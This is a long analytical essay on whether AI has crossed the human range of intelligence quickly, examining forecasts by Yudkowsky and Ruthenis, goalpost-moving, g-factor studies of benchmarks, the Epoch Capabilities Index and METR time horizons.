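AI may also fail at long jobs because small error rates add up over many steps, not because it lacks a capability. Suppose a job fails if any step fails, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. A five-step job then succeeds 77% of the time, and a fifty-step job about 8%. At 99% per step, the figures are 95% and 61%. An AI that rarely finishes a long job may therefore be only a few percentage points less reliable at each step than one that usually does.

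Writers also disagree about whether people would do better in the models' place. One pointed out that a model practises predicting text trillions of times, then does perhaps ten million short puzzles and tasks, and is then asked to do something that takes days, which it has never done. Another thought that people trained only on varied eight-hour school projects would struggle at first with a year-long one but would eventually manage it. The first writer, who had taught philosophy to undergraduates, remembered students who had only ever written three-paragraph essays and could not cope with a serious paper. Both agreed that people need only a few examples of a long task to become decent at it. This point supports the defence more than the unfinished jobs do, because ordinary adults have this ability and the models seem to lack it.

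Others reject premise 3. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes a commentary in *Nature* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They argue that once people make fair comparisons and drop their bias towards human ways of thinking, it is clear that "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent". This demand for fairness is a stronger objection to anyone who asks a machine to do what most people can't than to a defender of the premise who asks only for what nearly everyone can do.

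Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the most capable AI to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and they argue that such errors alone don't show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence. They also wouldn't infer broad ability from an excellent result on one type of test, which supports premise 2.

### Why imitation might stall near human level

Ruthenis's other explanation for AI's slow progress from village idiot to Einstein is that text by brilliant people is hard to collect. This could be true even if the models are as capable as they seem. Reinforcement learning can get around the shortage, but he considers it less general and less efficient with computing power.

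The years that language models have spent near human level may show where the supply of examples thins out, not how far Einstein is from the village idiot. A pupil who learns only by copying the rest of the class soon reaches the class average and then more or less stops. He would stop there whether the best pupil was slightly or far ahead of the average, so his stopping is no evidence of the distance between them. The plateau in language models may likewise be no evidence of the distance between human minds, so the design-distance claim could still be true.

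Imitating people can't be the only reason machines are slow to cross the human range. If it were, systems that don't learn from people would all cross it quickly. AlphaZero did, teaching itself chess and Go in hours by playing against itself. But older chess programs didn't learn by imitating people either, and they took decades.

Imitation may not stop at human level, because predicting what someone will write can be harder than writing it. For example, a hash function turns a text into a short code that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can publish a list of codes, each followed by its original text, by starting from the texts. A model that reads the list from left to right has to reverse each code to predict the text that follows. Similarly, scientists write down what their experiment showed, but predicting the results section of their paper requires knowing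 how the experiment would turn out. Pretraining therefore rewards abilities that none of the writers had.

A model may not acquire those abilities, because one that can't break the code loses only a few points and moves on to the next page. One sceptic thought a language model could predict the next word of a newly discovered alien species only if the aliens thought much as people do. By the same reasoning, a system that predicts what humans would say may never learn what a superintelligence would say.

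Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, makes a related argument about learning. People keep learning from whatever happens to them, which AI researchers call continual learning. Byrnes argues that training a system to imitate people doesn't make it a continual learner. He also believes that later training could never turn a language model into one, though he didn't set out to argue that. One reader who found his argument convincing thought that a general continual learner would quickly become superintelligent, which is the time claim applied to an AI that doesn't exist yet.

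Another reader thought the obstacle might be commercial. Models learn during reinforcement learning, but developers freeze them before release. A company that let its copy keep learning would have to start again every few months, when the developer released a better model. A third reader thought that if an assistant learned a hundred times more slowly than a person, its employer would have to show it a job 500 or 1,000 times instead of five or ten, and nobody would bother. This seems to be a real difference between the models and a slow-witted villager, and it is better evidence for premise 3 than any silly mistake.

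In 2025, one defender of the ladder thought that AI models supported Yudkowsky's remark about engine tweaks. Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 have roughly the same kind of design and training, with various refinements in GPT-5. On this view, the difference between them might be like that between the village idiot and Einstein, with a far smaller model as the chimpanzee. The comparison suggests that the two models are close in design, but researchers still needed time to find the refinements.

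The failure to foresee all this was a bigger mistake than Ruthenis allows. Ruthenis considers it fairly minor, on the grounds that Yudkowsky and his colleagues were right about intelligence and only failed to predict the quirks of AI that learns by imitation. But people wanted to know how AI would develop, whichever method its builders chose, and they couldn't learn that from a forecast that holds only for a method the builders haven't used yet.

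### If general capability comes last

The contributor quoted above on reinforcement learning thinks it is still plausible that AI will be able to run a whole civilisation in ten or twenty years. A second contributor agrees that current models have little fluid intelligence but expects AI to fully automate AI research within about five and a half years, and to exceed people at everything, including fluid intelligence, between three months and four years after that. On this forecast, AI would already be extremely superhuman in most fields by the time it matched humans at learning in general.

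Somebody asked how automated researchers with only crystallized intelligence could discover fluid intelligence. The second contributor gave several reasons to expect AI to gain it, and put about a quarter of the weight on large numbers of automated researchers finding a way. Another participant added that AI research today mostly consists of listing twenty obvious ideas and trying them, which might not need much fluid intelligence.

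If so, the ladder's rungs are in the wrong order for machines. An AI could do the work of leading researchers before it could learn an unfamiliar chore as readily as the village idiot does. Premise 3 would still be true, and the crossing might even be quick when it came. But anyone who waited for AI to reach the lowest human rung before becoming alarmed would find that AI was already doing most of the research.

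## The objection that defenders have moved the goalposts

The time claim is hard to defend if AI has been at the lowest human level since GPT-4, but it is not yet threatened if GPT-4 never had general capability. Critics suspect that some defenders deny GPT-4's generality because doing so protects the claim. In the 2025 thread on Yudkowsky's concession, a commenter who agreed that the models were poor at raw problem-solving still wrote that the goalpost-moving was "giving me vertigo". Another observed that companies had built programs that were not general AI but could do things most people had once assumed required it.

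### What moving a goalpost means

Moving the goalposts means changing the criterion for a claim after seeing a result, in a way that protects the claim. Someone who has used the same strict criterion all along hasn't done this, even if it has turned out to be convenient. Nor has someone who changes a criterion afterwards in a way that weakens their own view.

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists often protect a theory from contrary evidence and are often right to. In the 1840s, Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it had to be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune there in 1846. Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained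 Mercury's orbit without it. Lakatos called a series of such adjustments progressive if it predicts new facts and some of them turn out to be true, and degenerating if it only accommodates contrary evidence.

"GPT-4 was never general" has the same form as Le Verrier's unseen planet. It is a fair move if it predicts something that critics would not have expected. Three tests help to tell whether a particular person is moving a goalpost:

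1. Was the criterion in print before the system that it excludes?
2. Would this person have applied it to that system from a description alone, without knowing what happened next?
3. Does it say what would count as reaching the mark?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The table lists the signs several people said to look for, and when they said so.

| Who | When | Sign to look for |
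|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, later with Bostrom | 2006–2011 | A machine that copes with problems nobody prepared it for |
| Christiano | 2018 | AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year |
| Chollet | 2019 and 2024 | Nothing left that ordinary people find easy and AI finds hard |
| A critic on LessWrong | 2023 | Einstein's level within a year or so of GPT-4 |
| Ruthenis | 2023 and 2025 | A new science invented on the spot; later, a short list of practical feats |
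| Benson-Tilsen | 2025 | New mathematical concepts that mathematicians take up |
| A sceptic on LessWrong | 2025 | Realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours |

### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

The demand for generality was in print long before GPT-3, so defenders did not invent it to exclude language models. Bostrom and Yudkowsky anticipated the accusation in their 2011 chapter, which mentioned the objection that an ability stops counting as intelligence once AI researchers work out how to produce it, as happened to chess after Deep Blue. They answered that even the people who raised this objection agreed that something important was missing. Yudkowsky had complained in 2008 that people give AI no credit for abilities that come easily to humans.

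It is harder to say how he would have classified a language model if someone had described one to him in 2006. His remarks on Deep Blue suggest he would have asked whether it could handle anything its makers had not trained it for. But fluent speech is a late achievement in his story about the arrow, so he would probably have placed GPT-4 at the village idiot's level or higher if shown a long conversation with it. His definition sets no threshold for generality, since it describes generality only through examples.

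Yudkowsky hardly needs to argue that AI has not reached this capability, because he conceded in 2025 that the crossing from village idiot to Einstein was taking longer than he had thought. One detail of that concession does look like a small moved goalpost. In 2023 he described GPT-4 as already near human level, but in 2025 he said the village idiot level was "arguably" GPT-4o or o1, which cut the crossing so far from 30 months to at most 16. But he made this change in the same post in which he admitted the larger mistake.

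### People who named a finish line

Scholl, who thinks takeoff hasn't started, relies on Christiano's criterion, which passes all three tests. Christiano published it two years before GPT-3. He expected the world to be visibly strange, and most people to be alarmed, some years before the most powerful systems arrived. His criterion clearly places GPT-4 before takeoff, because the economy is not growing at anything like 50% a year. But a million village idiots would barely change the growth rate either, so the criterion can't show whether AI has reached the village idiot's level.

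Chollet does not defend the ladder, but people who deny that the models are general often borrow his argument. He published the ARC puzzles in 2019, before GPT-3, and AI has since nearly mastered the original set. ARC Prize responded with harder sets. This follows a rule Chollet had already given, though it may look like moving the goalposts. When OpenAI's o3 did well in December 2024, he wrote that general AI will have arrived when people can no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the newest model scored 62.7% on the third set with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9% with software that uses features OpenAI designed. People can solve all of it. AI may therefore soon meet Chollet's standard, unless someone invents a fourth set that is easy for people and hard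 for AI.

In 2025, Benson-Tilsen distinguished between proving something new and thinking of a new mathematical concept that other mathematicians find interesting. He expected machines to make gains wherever a problem could be worked through by something like algebra, but considered those gains weak evidence of general intelligence. He would find it surprising and alarming if mathematicians began taking concepts from a model's reasoning and building theories on them. After AI systems contributed to a few of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, a reader asked whether this had changed his mind. It did not have to under his published criterion, since a solved problem is not a new concept.

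He also left himself a way out by allowing that "a novel math concept that mathematicians then find interesting" might turn out to be a poor category too, and that AI might produce such concepts without getting much closer to general intelligence. If that happens and he drops the criterion, critics can fairly call that moving the goalposts, though he warned of the possibility in advance.

The sceptic who spoke of 8 to 16 hours set the clearest test. This contributor thought language models were worse than a child at acting in the world, citing Claude's terrible decisions when running a vending-machine business and its slow progress through a Pokémon video game. Competence at acting in the world would raise the contributor's belief in short timelines to at least 75%. When someone proposed a definition of competence, the contributor agreed that time horizons beyond 8 to 16 hours on realistic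 software tasks would be enough, and said they had already offered to bet money on it.

By METR's measurements, that has happened. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. Someone could still dispute whether those tasks are "realistic", because they are tidier than most real work. But anyone who made that promise should now either change their mind or say which realistic tasks they meant.

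### Grading Ruthenis

Ruthenis has made the strongest case that AI has not reached this capability, and his earlier views are documented well enough to judge. In a reply under *A Bear Case* that is evidently his, he recalls looking at GPT-3.5 in 2022, being unable to imagine further progress that did not immediately lead to superintelligence, and dreading GPT-4. He then set out a theory in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* on which such models had no general intelligence at all.

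This is a moved goalpost by the definition above. He had expected a takeoff from about that level, and when none came, he still expected a rapid takeoff but decided he had been wrong about the level. He is unusually open about the change, though. Whether it was a good one depends on what he has predicted since.

Ruthenis posted his forecasts on 5 March 2025 and put about 80% on the overall picture. He mostly expected AI to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI, by the end of 2025, though he allowed that it might take years. He did not say what score would count, and Epoch added a harder fourth tier four months later. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had solved the one remaining problem in that tier that no AI had solved. His forecast was about nine months too early for the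 fourth tier. AI's success on it does not count against his theory, because he had called the benchmark "not that difficult".

He made a firmer prediction about mathematics as a whole, which he did not expect longer reasoning to solve. He also doubted that models could solve the Millennium Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. If mathematics were solved, he wrote, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) described work from the same model behind OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the seven problems. OpenAI warned that results without a formal, machine-checked proof could contain errors. "Solved" is too vague to say that his exception now applies, but this is closer to it than he expected.

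Ruthenis also predicted that GPT-5 would improve on GPT-4.5 even less than GPT-4.5 had improved on GPT-4. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, compared with 60 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which he had listed among the models that met his expectations. METR later cut some recent figures by 20%, but even with that cut GPT-5's horizon would be nearly three times as long. The forecast looks wrong, although he had partly meant a much larger model and correctly suspected that OpenAI would give the name to something else. He had also said that the improvements would include "meaningless benchmark jumps", so a higher score could never show that he was mistaken.

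Ruthenis made his worst forecast in the comments. A reader guessed that companies would roughly double the length of their training problems every six months and that the models would keep up. Ruthenis predicted that this would somehow not work, and that more training would extend the models' horizons only very slightly. The best horizon METR had measured went from about one hour when he wrote to at least 16 hours a year later. He named no length at which progress would stop, so he could still say that the limit lies ahead. He had already objected in print, before the longer horizons were measured, that METR's tasks are unrealistically clean.

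His claim that reinforcement learning would not spread far beyond tasks with easily checked answers has held up better. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, describes reasoning models that were much better at mathematics, logic and coding but still could not book a flight or organise an event. One senior employee at an AI company lengthened his forecasts because of this. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) points to an industry that builds practice environments where models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. This training would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job by themselves.

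That evidence is mostly from 2025. Ruthenis expected the rival views to become implausible by the end of that year, and he was plainly wrong. 80,000 Hours reported that in early 2026 many people thought Claude Opus 4.5 and the tools built around it were beginning to solve the problem of autonomy. A forecaster at METR writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that predictions about software engineering made on 14 January 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later.

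Of the forecasts that have come due, one held for about a year, one missed by months in the other direction, and those on GPT-5, horizons and rival views look wrong. This is a poor record for his claim that the models have little room left to improve.

The part of Ruthenis's prediction that concerns the ladder can't be tested for years. He expects someone to find a different approach, probably in the 2030s, after which AI will kill everyone within a year by default. Critics would not expect anything like this, so in Lakatos's terms it is a new prediction. One reader calculated that if little changes for eight years and then one year contains as much progress as all eight, progress has to become about eight times as fast. By the same reader's figures, the switch to transformers, the design behind today's language models, changed the speed of improvement by less than a factor of two. Ruthenis's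 theory therefore predicts an event without precedent in the field.

This kind of grading is harsher on people who make forecasts than on people who don't. In a 2022 dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor argued that Yudkowsky had made dramatic, overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, but acknowledged that the examples were cherry-picked. Another replied that a mixed record comes with entering a new field, and that most people stay off such lists only because they never made a large claim. That is a reason to think better of Ruthenis than of defenders who named no criterion, but it isn't a reason to believe forecasts that failed.

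### The critics under the same tests

Critics have been inconsistent about dates. Shlegeris wrote in 2025 that the mistake had become more and more obvious over eight years, which starts the count in 2017, before there was any plausible candidate for the village idiot. His own version of the argument, about AI going from nearly useless to able to overpower humanity, doesn't need a start date. But critics who say that AI reached the lowest human level and then progressed slowly do need one, and most chose it after the slow progress had already happened.

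The exception is a LessWrong user who, soon after GPT-4's release, placed it slightly above the village idiot and read the ladder as predicting an AI at Einstein's level in about a year. The year passed without such an AI. Defenders can still dispute where this critic placed GPT-4, but they cannot say the critic chose the model with hindsight.

*Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive* goes further and argues that GPT-4 is "arguably way past human intelligence already". People test a model on the words they care about, such as the country that Nairobi is the capital of, but training gives every word equal weight, and GPT-2 was already better than people at predicting an arbitrary next word. GPT-4 rivals human experts at the few predictions that people value, even though its training never singled them out, and the essay infers that its overall ability must be enormous.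 The essay concludes that if danger was supposed to begin at a human level of cognitive power, people should take some comfort in still being alive.

The essay concedes that it has no principled measure of generality, which is the thing in dispute. Next-word prediction is also a strange scale for comparing the village idiot with Einstein. GPT-2 passed both at once on that scale, since neither could do what it did, so crossing the human range took no time. Anyone who adopts this measure can argue that the crossing turned out to be harmless, but cannot also complain that it was slow.

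The four academics who declared in *Nature* that today's AI is generally intelligent also published their criterion after the systems existed. It would be unfair to accuse them of lowering the bar just because they ask for less than genius, since matching the village idiot was always a low bar. Only dropping the ability to learn something unfamiliar, which was part of the 2006 definition, would lower it.

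### Correcting a bad proxy

Defenders can reasonably reply that a proxy for general intelligence, meaning an easily visible achievement that is supposed to go with it, may be a bad one. Hofstadter expected in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and Alan Turing proposed conversation as the test. A reader of *A Bear Case* cited both as mistakes about which tasks need general intelligence. Deep Blue won at chess but could do nothing else, so it would have been silly to call it general just because it met Hofstadter's criterion.

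Exams may have failed in the same way. People who score well on them can usually also get along in society and improve some part of it. One LessWrong commenter compared language models to a monkey's paw, which grants wishes in ways that disappoint the wisher. The models become good at whatever people measure, but the ability the measurement was supposed to stand for improves much less.

The reply gives a reason why a defender may drop a proxy, but a failed prediction should usually also lower the defender's confidence in the claim. Someone in 2022 might have been 80% sure of the time claim and, independently, 80% sure that a machine as fluent as GPT-3.5 must be general. If both were true, a takeoff would have followed quickly. None did, which rules out the 64% chance that both were true. That leaves 16% for the time claim being true and the proxy false, 16% for the reverse, and 4% for both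 being false. The probability of the time claim is now 16/36, or 44%. The numbers are invented, but anyone who started with these probabilities and is still 80% sure of the time claim has moved a goalpost, even if the new criterion is better than the old one.

Someone who had always doubted the proxy might have given 95% to the time claim but only 50% to fluency being a sign of generality. For them, the same failure lowers the time claim to about 90%. So it matters what a defender would have said beforehand. Ruthenis's memory of GPT-3.5 puts him nearer the first case, while Chollet, who published his doubts about such proxies in 2019, is nearer the second.

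Correcting proxies also has a cost for anyone who wants warning. Asked what would change his mind, Ruthenis pointed to a list that one reader summarised as finishing Pokémon at the first attempt, solving coding, and making human decision-makers superfluous. The reader complained that this amounted to promising to believe in general AI once it was here. Another defended the list, since easier tests had misled people before, but admitted that it might leave nobody able to see general AI coming until the last moment. (A third wanted to know why on earth Pokémon should require general intelligence.)

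In the same discussion, someone challenged the sceptics to design a test that AI would not master until a crucial invention arrived, because people kept trying and the models kept mastering the tests. A sceptic proposed playing new board or computer games against average people, finding and finishing jobs on freelance websites, and enrolling at a remote university and graduating. These tests were published in March 2025, have clear criteria for passing, and can be applied to systems that don't exist yet. But the village idiot would not graduate, and he would probably struggle to win freelance work. Only the new games, if played against people like him, test for the lowest human level, so a defender who insists on the degree is asking for more than the village idiot's ability.

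## Whether uneven abilities can be placed on one ladder

An AI might beat average people at a game it has never seen and still fail to earn a living on a freelance website, or the other way round. Critics and defenders argue about which test matters, but both assume that the AI has a place on the ladder. That assumption is fairly safe for a person but much less so for an AI with uneven abilities.

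### Why one score works fairly well for people

The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed *g*, the common factor in people's test scores, in 1904. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one weighted sum of test scores typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation among people. Versions of *g* from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement. So a person's vocabulary score helps predict their puzzle score, and one number is a reasonable summary, although it leaves out about half the variation.

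Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman proposed a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson suggested in 1916 that every test draws on a sample of many small abilities, so two tests correlate whenever their samples overlap, and nothing inside the head corresponds to *g*. Either way, the correlations are facts about human beings, who have similar brains and mostly go through childhood and school. Chess skill correlates with other mental skills in people, but Deep Blue could play chess without having those other skills. Engineers can build machines with any combination of abilities that the available methods allow.

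### One model, five tasks

Suppose a model attempts five tasks, and researchers know how the weakest and the strongest adult did on each. They can put the model's result on a common scale, with the weakest adult at 0 and the strongest at 100:

place = 100 × (model − weakest adult) ÷ (strongest adult − weakest adult)

All the figures in this table are invented.

| Task | Weakest adult | Strongest adult | Model | Model's place |
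|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages it can translate | 1 | 21 | 29 | 140 |
| Mathematics problems solved, out of 50 | 0 | 40 | 48 | 120 |
| Working programs written, out of 20 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| Office errands finished unaided, out of 20 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 10 |
| Points in a card game learned an hour ago | 20 | 60 | 0 | −50 |

Averaging the model's five results places it at 60, well inside the human range. Using only its worst result places it at −50, below the village idiot, and using only its best places it at 140, above Einstein. None of these rules could place a person outside the range, because the range is made up of people.

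Critics who say AI has been within the human range for years judge it by something like its average performance across tasks. Noah Smith, who thinks machines smarter than people are already here, judges it by the tasks it does best. Defenders who say AI has not reached the lowest human rung, because it can't do something nearly everyone can, judge it by the tasks it does worst. Chollet's standard, that no task should be easy for people but hard for AI, is a strict version of this last approach.

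Each rule gives absurd results when applied mechanically. By the averaging rule, if the model could translate 81 languages, its place in that row would be 400 and its average 112, above the strongest adult, though it would be just as bad at cards as before. By the worst-task rule, Einstein's rung depends on his worst task. By the best-task rule, a pocket calculator has long ranked above him because of its arithmetic.

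### Skill and the ability to acquire it

A defender can answer that the card game matters because it is the only row that tests for intelligence, and that it is the worst row only by coincidence. Chollet gave the basis for this argument in 2019, when he distinguished skill from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills and defined intelligence as that efficiency. The definition ARC Prize uses accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how different the test is from the practice.

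Two players who win equally often at a card game have the same skill. But if one has played 50 hands and the other has played a million after mastering forty similar games, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. With unlimited training data, a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill, so a high score doesn't show how well the system would handle something its makers did not anticipate. ARC Prize therefore defines general AI as a system that matches the learning efficiency of humans.

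This is a better reason to call the model sub-human than the fact that it fails at something, and it fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on problems that nobody prepared for. But it makes four of the five rows nearly irrelevant, including those that would make a mathematician or programmer worry about their job. Someone who cares about what AI will do to the world has little reason to ignore a skill because it took a lot of resources to acquire.

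### What AI benchmarks have in common

The invented model is lopsided by design, but researchers have measured how lopsided real models are by applying Spearman's method, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. Krakauer did this for major models released up to 2025 and reports an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) both used scores from Artificial Analysis, which runs a public leaderboard, so their results are not fully independent. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from the research group Epoch AI, used the group's own collection of scores. The table gives the share of the variation in scores that a single dimension explains in each study, though the methods differ a little.

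| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at several settings) | 12 | 79% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | those from 2023 on | about 50% |
| *People, for comparison* | | | 40–60% |

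By this measure, models are at least as one-dimensional as people, which is good evidence that their scores on different tests are related. The subject of the test matters surprisingly little. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Part of the agreement arises because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so a sample that spans several years will show a large common factor whatever the models are like inside. Giving the same tests to five-year-olds and adults together would produce a very large *g* for the same reason. When Zhu subtracted the score predicted by each model's release date from its actual score, the main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty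 was wide enough to include no fall at all. Krakauer found that one dimension explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% among four models released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend.

The choice of tests also matters, because factor analysis can find only the abilities that the tests cover. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover most of human intelligence. AI may need a different set. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its 75% figure partly as a criticism of current benchmarks, because the figure suggests that many of them measure the same thing.

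A single common factor does not capture all the structure in models' results. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six possible structures using the answers of more than 4,000 openly available models, many of them modified copies of a few originals. The structure that predicted unseen answers with the smallest error had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Larger models were usually better, but progress on one benchmark sometimes went with worse results on another. Zhu hid the scores on benchmarks of professional work and tool use, one benchmark at a time, and predicted them from the others. A plain average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation and three factors accounted for 81%, but the plain average did better under a different family of statistical methods.

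None of these studies shows that models belong on the same scale as people. A correlation depends on how models differ from one another, so it doesn't change if every model scores 50 points lower on one test. The common factor would be the same even if every existing model were worse than the weakest adult at learning a card game. Ilić and Gignac concluded that their factor was better described as achievement than intelligence, and found little evidence of fluid intelligence.

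### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed attempt to give each model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. Benchmarks become useless once models score near 100%, so a model from 2020 and one from 2025 have rarely taken the same useful tests. The index gets round this by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is at the same time:

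expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 of 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *a* of 2, the formula gives GPT-4 about 31% and GPT-5 about 79%.

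A program starts with rough values and adjusts all of them until the expected scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. That is enough because two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks and requires at least four scores for each model. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

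Ho and colleagues write that a single number can't really capture AI capability, but that they assumed it could for simplicity. The assumption works quite well. Their formula accounts for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The errors differ by developer, though. Anthropic's Claude models did better than expected at coding and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

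Epoch's later analysis found the same pattern as a second dimension. Models score higher on it for doing well at tasks that involve operating software, and lower for doing well at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, and the five lowest all came from OpenAI. This dimension is barely larger than random data would produce, and the first dimension matters far more.

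The second dimension may help explain the first. Epoch describes two worlds in which the scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one separately. Claude's profile seems to match what Anthropic chose to work on, which Epoch takes as weak evidence for the contingent world.

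If the world is deep, a model's position on the index is close to what Yudkowsky meant the ladder to measure. If it is contingent, the index is more like a record of spending, and it could rise past any human score while models' ability to learn unfamiliar tasks hardly improved. Epoch suggests giving models an unusual test and seeing whether the results follow the common factor, but outsiders can't tell which tests are unusual because they don't know what the models were trained on.

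The ladder also implies distances between levels of ability, which the index measures poorly. Epoch says that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The statistical model determines the size of such steps, so the index can't show whether the human range is short.

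### Adding people to the index

General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* estimated the capability of groups of people with the same formula it used for AI models. When every benchmark was included, average people came out above experts with doctorates. Experts had mostly taken scientific tests, while average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, for which the formula gave a lot of credit because they have been hard for AI, though they are easy for humans.

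This absurd result is partly due to missing data. When the researchers assumed that experts would score 100% on the tests that average people found easy, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. For their main results, they removed eight of the 38 benchmarks, those whose difficulty for humans differs most from their difficulty for machines. The groups then fell in the expected order, with average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53.

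By these figures, AI passed average people in December 2022 and experts in May 2025, and a straight-line forecast has it passing top performers in October 2027, 58 months after it passed average people. But the researchers had removed the tests on which people have the advantage, and they say the results cover only technical and scientific skills. The top of the range also rests on only two scores, one top player's on an image-based test and a three-time Olympiad gold medallist's in mathematics. A defender who judges AI by what it still can't do would reject the scale regardless of the dates.

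### Dropping the ladder

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* argues that the two cannot share a one-dimensional scale. Its author had expected language models to improve at about the same rate across all tasks, which would have made a shared scale reasonable. Instead, the models could program but not order a pizza, and the author could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities.

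One commenter replied that uneven abilities were a problem for the ladder before AI. A chimpanzee would probably beat an athletic man at choosing a route through the trees and avoiding weak branches, yet people readily rank it below him. This shows that a scale can be useful despite exceptions. But the chimpanzee has few such advantages, while current models are ahead of most people across whole subjects.

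The commenter who expected AI to overtake people at almost everything within five years conceded that a single scale doesn't describe today's models well, but thought it still describes the larger change. When asked, the post's author said that even if AI soon surpassed people broadly, one line would be a poor way to show it.

The commenter's reply is correct but limited. All three rules would place the model below the human range if its best place in the invented table were below 0, and above the range if its worst were above 100. The rules give different results only between these extremes. Counting tasks instead of averaging places avoids arbitrary units. The invented model beats the weakest adult at four of the five tasks and the strongest at two, and these counts would stay the same if it learned another 52 languages.

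Counting still requires someone to choose the tasks, preferably before seeing the results. "Almost everything" can also exclude the ability the defenders care about most. A model could beat the best humans at 95 tasks out of 100 and still be worse than a dull adult at learning something new, if learning were among the other five.

One reader of the post hoped that uneven abilities would be good for safety, because an AI with gaps would sometimes make serious errors of judgment and might never reach runaway self-improvement. Whether that holds depends on where the gaps are, since an AI could be good at AI research and still bad at card games.

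## What AI systems can do without help

The critics' second premise is that AI has reached the bottom of the human range, the level of the village idiot. A slow-witted adult can learn a new chore after being shown how, and can then do it unsupervised. Researchers now test AI on both abilities, learning something unfamiliar and finishing a job alone. Nearly all their tests compare AI with people far more capable than the village idiot, so an AI that fails one may still be his equal.

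### Long tasks with checkable answers

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) to express AI ability in human terms, and describes its current method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. It pays professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent attempts each task six times. METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which gives the chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes 50%.

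The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works. An agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

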